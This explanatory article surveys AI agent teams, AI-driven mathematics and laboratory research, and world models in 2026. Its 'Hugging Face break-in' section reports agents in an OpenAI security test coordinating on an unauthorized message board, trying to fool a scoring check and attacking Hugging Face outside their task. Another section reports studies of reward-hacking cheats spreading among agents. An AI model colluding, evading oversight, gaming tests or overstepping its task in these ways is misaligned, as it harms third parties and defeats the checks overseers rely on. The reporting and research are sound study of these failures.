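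On hard tasks, much of the team's advantage came from checking. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped as soon as its own tests passed. When rebuilding a database tool, it passed 47% of the hidden tests alone, 77% with subagents, and 75% with the extra sentence. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone because it worked longer before stopping. So some of a team's advantage comes from making up for early stopping, which is becoming less of a problem in newer models.

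A team was more likely to help on long runs. When Lyu and colleagues kept a team and a single agent working for hours on three hard tasks, the team eventually overtook the single agent on two of them at equal cost, though only one lead was clear. On that task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had put all 7,728 lines of its program into one file, while the team had written 22 files. Part of the benefit came from workers starting with empty context windows. A single agent can also start afresh, and clearing its window every three hours helped about as much as adding subagents for the same money.

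A team can also save time if the parts are separable. On a second benchmark, NL2Repo, the tests check each module of a program separately. After five minutes, the team had passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for one agent. On ProgramBench, where nothing works until someone connects the modules, the team had no early lead.

Searching is the easiest kind of work to share, which is one reason teams of agents do well at proving theorems. Anthropic had 45 agents sharing a forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, but the team used four times as many tokens and could look in more places. In the same parts of the code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both was worthwhile.

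Agents did less well at building something together. When Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to make a fantasy game, all the games were bad. The older models proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them, because the changes conflicted. Most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files.

### What a checker adds

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a checker catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then corrects them. One step in a thousand still leaves an error:

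0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 errors per step

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%, which is the best argument for having a team at all.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent from step to step and between worker and checker. Dependence between steps does little harm. If the agent never errs on half the tasks and has a 98% success rate per step on the other half, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but about 57% of runs succeed without a checker.

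Dependence between worker and checker does much more damage. Say that half the worker's errors come from misreading the task in a way that the checker shares, so that it never catches them, and that it catches nine in ten of the rest:

0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055 errors per step

0.9945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58

Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps, because they would all miss the same half. Even an unlimited number would leave the chance at about 61%.

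The figure of one half is only illustrative, but agents built on the same model do tend to behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 of them at once on the game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, over half of a swarm that was free to build anything impressive chose one of two projects, and those agents ran into similar failures.

Lyu and colleagues' study of coding agents includes an example of a shared blind spot. They read 17 single-agent runs and found that every one ended right after a check passed. For a database tool, the agent's own tests had never connected to a database. Comparing the new program with the original avoids this problem because the model's misunderstandings don't affect the original, so the best check is often something other than another agent.

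Kim and colleagues report that teams without a central checker amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with one. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### Teams at work in 2026

Rewriting an existing program in another language suits agents well, because the old version shows what the new one should do. The best-known case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its creator, Sumner, describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). According to *The Rustification of Bun*, Sumner ran about 50 Claude Code workflows that turned about 500,000 lines of the language Zig into over a million lines of Rust, in 11 days and for about $165,000. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz reconstructed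 the process from the project's history. Claude Code first wrote the Rust without compiling it, saving a change about every nine seconds. Several rounds of revision then ran in parallel, including one that removed code that bypasses Rust's safety checks.

For comparison, The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* reports that before such tools existed, about ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines of code.

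Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in the project's success. But the new version is in real use. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on it since June and that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside an ordinary installation of Claude Code, which supports his account.

GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its own Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

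Consumer agents spread quickly in the autumn. OpenAI launched Dots in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, without waiting for an instruction each time. Meta's Muse competes directly with Dots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure is evidence of demand for a personal assistant, but it does not measure how many people kept using Muse, and it is not evidence that teams of agents have taken over much office work.

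### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 about 1,200 agents formed a team on their own. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software by a specified route and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the practice programs could not be broken into that way.

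According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks then looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and began using an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that the agents had a way to produce any of the codes within four hours. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and disqualify them, and they spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not built. To learn more about the scoring, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive.

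The team organized itself much as a designer might have organized it. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of theirs. Agents agreed on signals for claiming or stopping a piece of work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the outcome, which a lone agent cannot do. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left to run these experiments. METR thinks that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results, although the team never found a general way to trick the scoring in the period METR studied.

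The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. They joined because it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. One researcher said these agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they joined, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

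METR's access was unusually good, but its three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading and found that it made mistakes. The same model also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, thought these terms were far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same powers as those who investigate air crashes.

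### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether contact with other agents causes cheating, which a single incident can't show. The study ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most team experiments, an agent could also open a file showing its teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

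| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, nothing yet in the file | 33% |
| Only honest work in the file | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the file | 94% |
| A cheat in the file after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The 33% cheating rate was largely due to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

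In the last row, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat cheated too. Catching an error therefore helps less than the arithmetic of checkers implies if the rejected work stays where other agents can copy it.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a new task with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect seems to come from the conversation. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. After three more rounds, one planted cheater's example had raised cheating from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But no agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks.

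Most of these results come from one model, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna, which made up about four-fifths of the agents. The other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, some less often. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more than its OpenAI rival. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

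Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the shared file had marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the remaining copying.

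## Can AI do scientific research on its own?

Vaid's remedy for copied cheating is hidden tests, which work only if someone can write them. That is usually possible for a programming problem but may take months in a laboratory for a scientific question. This is the main difficulty for artificial scientists, one of the ten entries.

In that entry, MIT Technology Review expects AI agents to go from helping researchers to doing research themselves. Its examples include AI co-scientists, which read papers and suggest hypotheses to a human scientist, and an experiment in which OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated biology laboratory. The entry also includes a warning that AI narrows what scientists study. By December, AI had solved the best-known open problem in mathematics. Its laboratory results were useful but far more modest.

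### Propose, test, interpret, revise

Most research is a cycle of proposing an idea, testing it, interpreting the result and revising the idea. Language models have made it very easy to propose ideas, so the pace now depends largely on testing. A thousand consecutive tests take a week if each lasts ten minutes, but 38 years if each lasts two weeks. Running many tests at once helps only as far as equipment and money allow.

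The reliability of the test matters as much as its speed. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right and the test wrongly passes 5% of the others. After 1,000 proposals, about 51 have passed, 50 of them wrong, and a person has to sort through them. If the test never passes a wrong proposal, only the right one is left, however bad the other 999 were.

Mathematics has a test of nearly this quality in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A simple example is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd:

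1. The author defines "odd": n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1.
2. The author states the theorem: if n is odd, then n² is odd.
3. The proof has to supply a whole number that fits the definition for n². The number 2k² + 2k will do, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks the steps. If the author had offered 2k² + k instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

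The author can be an AI model, which reads the error message and tries again unsupervised, thousands of times if necessary. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported using this method to solve nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

However, Lean checks only the theorem someone typed in, which may not be the one in the headline. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examines them in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), he counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but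 its code covers only an intermediate result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it covered more. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### From unit distance to Navier–Stokes

When the list appeared in April, AI's results in mathematics still looked fairly modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial of the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

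In May an internal OpenAI model went well beyond that by disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any positive δ, the number of such pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model proved that, for some fixed positive δ, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. A person had posed the problem, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

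The next result was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as a propeller's. The equation on the right means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, given a suitable smooth force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

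How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity (2026), they were building on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and Buckmaster posted about their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Outsiders can't settle this from the proof, because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

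On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force (f = 0). Terence Tao describes the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) and calls the proof heavily AI-assisted.

OpenAI needed 17 hours to formalize its 166-page proof in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours for the same job, or 800 hours a page, and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But this compares hours of labor with elapsed hours. If 1,000 agents worked the whole time, they spent 17,000 agent-hours, about an eighth of the human figure. The time saved is very large either way, but the money saved depends on what an agent-hour costs.

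### Computer science in October

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. It says that it is NP-hard, and so in practice hopeless for large puzzles, to distinguish a puzzle where nearly all the rules can hold at once from one where almost none can.

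The AI proof is important mostly because computer scientists had already shown that many other results follow if the conjecture is true. For example, a well-known algorithm for dividing a network in two, so as to cut as many links as possible, always cuts at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard too. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

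People contributed more to a result from the same week. An internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for two basic problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof. The running time for the first problem falls from about n² to n^1.9992. The difference is too small to notice in practice, but researchers had argued that many other problems are hard by assuming that no such improvement exists.

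### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part exactly ½. Their positions govern how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value.

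In August, a staff member at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but, drawing on decades of earlier work by mathematicians, raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. By October, AI had produced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay to the left of some vertical line with real part below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof, which was unusual for an AI proof that year.

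On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Few people had expected one so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Tao had recently speculated that a proof might come around 2050. Forecasters with good track records had put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

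Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
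4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they can't accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The third check rules out the problem Buzzard found in OpenAI's papers. The fourth addresses a possible bug in Lean itself, which had one earlier in the year. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the results for all 175,187 files. One of the independent checkers checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

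Nobody yet understands the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and ended up with more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge as calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring new methods, but people or other models will have to extract any that this one contains. Mathematicians also have a 900-page draft to work through, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared privately months earlier.

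The human contribution is hard to measure here. In the statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge mentions only finding the proof "working with Claude". Alpöge is a professional number theorist, so the model was not acting alone, but no person could have written 17 million lines.

Some supporters of formal proof worry that mathematics is being formalized too quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but oppose calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. They think a badly done effort would be more likely to cause lasting damage than just waste resources. A slightly wrong definition can still compile, and later proofs may build on it.

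### Codes and ciphers

Cryptography relies on mathematical problems believed to be hard, so AI that is good at mathematics is bound to affect it. In October an internal Claude model worked out the origin of some unexplained numbers in widely used US encryption standards. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers, and some people suspected a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), they came from an ordinary random number generator seeded from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result, which is easy to do once you know where to look.

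The next findings concerned lattice cryptography, the main candidate for encryption that quantum computers can't break. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in the position of a point near a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers presenting results from an internal Claude model, with machine-checked proofs. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain grids with extra structure. Its running time grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n, far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the new US standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

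The public has no proof to check for the most serious findings. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The people involved mostly decided what to disclose and to whom. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the NSA wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

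### Laboratories without a proof checker

The biology experiment in the magazine's entry used Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers order through software. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the machinery of cells in a test tube instead of growing living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, a program checked that the robots could make them, and the robots mixed them and measured the protein. GPT-5 then read the data and designed the next round.

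After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost was 40% below the previous best, and the yield per liter had risen by 27%. OpenAI says slow iteration is the main obstacle in much of biology, and autonomous laboratories are meant to remove it.

The robots measured actual protein, so GPT-5 could not have invented the improvement, but the confirmation is narrow. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, lists several limits from the project's paper. Only six of the 12 other proteins the team tried were detectable. Repeated measurements varied by more than 40% until staff adjusted the ingredients by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. The final cost of $422 a gram is a record for small automated reactions, but a group at Northwestern University has reported $36 to $55 with a different method at bench scale.

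That variation shows the difference from Lean. If two measurements of the same mixture typically differ by 17%, a mixture that looks 10% better may not be better, so the laboratory has to repeat the measurement. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because both finding an answer and verifying it are difficult.

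In an earlier experiment, from December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a method of cloning DNA, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports. Human scientists carried out each version and uploaded the data. OpenAI says the final procedure was more than 79 times as efficient as the original. Both projects improved a known procedure whose performance could be measured numerically, the kind of laboratory problem that most resembles mathematics.

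Materials research has the same trouble with verification. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays, and each result feeds into the next experiment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops everything until a graduate student logs in and tries to fix it. Interpreting the results has been a bigger problem than these breakdowns. In 2023 the laboratory reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and other outside chemists reexamined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

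### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The warning in the magazine's entry comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature later accepted. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Human experts labeled a sample, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed papers and false alarms.

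To measure breadth, the team used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew many batches of papers and measured how widely each was spread, which they called its "diameter". The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for the others. Papers citing the same earlier work also cited one another 22% less often if that work had used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

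According to the abstract, AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". That figure compares AI papers with other papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so science as a whole can't have contracted by anything like that much. The study also can't establish cause, as its authors say. They found that AI research is concentrated where data are plentiful, so part of the effect may be that people use AI where it works.

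*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports a more positive result from over a million papers. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which the study defines as novelty combined with later citations. The two findings can both be true, because papers may each combine ideas in a new way and still concentrate on the same few subjects. The creativity measure also includes citations, and AI papers attract more of them, whatever the reason.

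Neither study provides much evidence about AI that does research on its own. The most common methods in Hao and colleagues' data include support vector machines and other techniques that are decades old, and they call their analysis of the language-model era preliminary. Ding and colleagues count citations over ten years, so their results cover few recent tools. Agents that choose their own research questions could make the crowding worse if all the copies of a model choose similar projects, or reduce it if someone instructs them to work on different ones.

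### OpenAI's research intern

In March 2026 OpenAI set out a plan for an AI "research intern" by September and a fully automated research system by 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called both dates plausible in October 2025, according to Chen (2026) in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day.

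Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI also mostly measured activity. More code and more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress, as OpenAI admits, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. If agents made half of a researcher's job ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast.

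Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In October, agents still completed fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks without help. OpenAI met the September target in the limited sense it had defined, since an intern under direction may need correcting, but it has published little on how reliably its agents handle work lasting several days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what the agents write. OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, would require much more of this planning.

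### Research on AI safety

Automating safety research would be especially useful if AI is advancing faster than people can study it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method, read the score and try again, much as it would with Lean. The results may not carry over to failures that nobody knows how to measure, or to much larger models.

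Choosing what to work on is a different skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. A model that guessed would score 60% or higher about one time in 25, so the result is weak evidence of any judgment, particularly because this was the best of several models.

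Newer models have not done better. When Wang (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Better training may eventually change this, but good training examples are scarce. A proof attempt can be checked in minutes, whereas a research proposal may take years to show its worth, and nobody usually finds out what a rejected proposal would have achieved.

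## What are world models, and do they give AI a grasp of the physical world?

A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Software can use these predictions to compare several actions before a machine carries one out. This could help a robot that stacks plates in a kitchen, because it can't reliably predict the result of each move and learning by breaking plates is expensive.

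In the magazine's entry on world models, Grace Huckins suggests that world models could escape some limits of language models. As one example of those limits, Huckins cites a language model that was trained on simulated New York taxi trips and fails when it has to take detours. But the study behind this example tested several models, and one of them handled detours quite well.

### Trying out actions in advance

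In 1943 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Neural network researchers had taken up the idea by the early 1990s, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, a 2026 essay from World Labs, a startup co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

Modern work on world models goes back to *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha, then at Google Brain, and Jürgen Schmidhuber. *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), credits it with the first systematic treatment of the idea in deep learning. One of Ha and Schmidhuber's agents learned to drive in a racing game using a model of that game. Another practiced in a "dream", a version of a game that its own world model generated, and then played the real game.

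Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, gives the term a stricter meaning. At any moment the world is in some state, which includes the position, speed and other properties of every object. An agent never has access to the state itself. It receives observations, such as camera images, and takes actions that change the state. A world model imitates this loop with two functions, and a planner makes use of them:

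1. An **encoder** E turns an observation o into a list of numbers that represents the state: z = E(o).
2. A **transition function** F predicts the next state from the current state and an action a: z′ = F(z, a). Applying it repeatedly predicts where a whole sequence of actions leads.
3. A **planner** tries out many sequences and picks the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal g. It might, for example, minimize ‖z_H − g‖², the squared distance after H steps.

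Suppose a cart is standing still on a rail, and the goal is for it to stand still one meter to the right two seconds later. At the start of each second there are two possible actions: a push to the right, which adds 1 m/s to the cart's speed, and a push to the left, which subtracts 1 m/s. With position x and speed v as the state, the transition function is

F(x, v; right) = (x + v + 1, v + 1)

F(x, v; left) = (x + v − 1, v − 1)

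The start is (0, 0) and the goal is (1, 0). Two steps allow four sequences:

| Actions | Predicted position | Predicted speed | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| left, right | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| left, left | −3 | −2 | 20 |

The planner chooses a push to the right, then one to the left. It would usually make only the first push, then take a new picture and plan again, in case the cart had not moved as predicted.

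This toy example shows some of the difficulties. One photo gives the cart's position but not its speed, so the encoder needs at least two frames. The number of sequences doubles with every step and reaches about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps, so a real planner can only sample some of them or gradually improve a first guess. Errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the last one. If the model overestimates a steady speed of 1 m/s by 1%, its predicted position is a meter off after 100 seconds.

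### Renderers, simulators and planners

Many products that companies call world models don't have all of these parts. World Labs describes the term as one of the "most overloaded" in AI, since people apply it to a video model that produces impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that calculates combustion correctly. Its essay sorts the products by what they output:

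| Kind | Output | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Images for people to look at | The result looks right |
| Simulator | Shapes and physical properties that programs can compute with | Geometry and physics are accurate |
| Planner | Actions for a robot or other agent | The actions achieve the goal |

The division is useful because success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at another. In the essay's example, the buildings in a generated drone shot look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the city.

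World Labs, which sells a simulator, considers simulators the most consequential kind of world model because an accurate simulation can produce both images and the effects of actions. Its classification has no obvious place for models that predict an abstract state that isn't meant for people to view and that physics engines can't use, although some of the most interesting research in 2026 was on such models.

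The complaint that "world model" has become a marketing label seems fair to me. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports that makers of video generators, robots and game engines have all put the term in their plans, and it counts Nvidia's robot model GR00T 2 among the year's milestones. A reasonable test is whether a product can predict how the results of two actions would differ from the same starting point. A video generator that accepts only an opening prompt does poorly on this test, however good its videos look.

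The world-model label attracts money. Companies in physical AI, a broader category than world models, raised $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025, according to CB Insights figures in 科技日报. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*).

### Genie: video that responds

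Google DeepMind's Genie systems generate video that a user can steer. The first, from 2024, learned from gameplay videos with no record of which buttons the players pressed. Part of the network compared successive frames and assigned each change one of eight codes, which then served as the controls. That December, Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single picture into a 3D environment that a person or an AI agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse. The company wanted an unlimited supply of environments to train and test agents.

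Genie 3, from August 2025, starts from a text description and runs at 24 frames a second. It generates frames one at a time, using up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. This is a sort of transition function, with recent frames as the state and the user's controls as the action.

A renderer of this kind keeps no separate 3D record of the scene, so a place can change when the user returns to it. Suppose a user passes a red door, walks around for several minutes and comes back. If the frames with the door are no longer available to the model, it has to generate that spot again and may not produce a red door. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, puts the limit for a consistent scene at two minutes for Genie 4 and one minute for Genie 3. The Decoder's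 article gives "multiple minutes" for Genie 3, so the limit probably depends on the scene and on how strictly people judge consistency.

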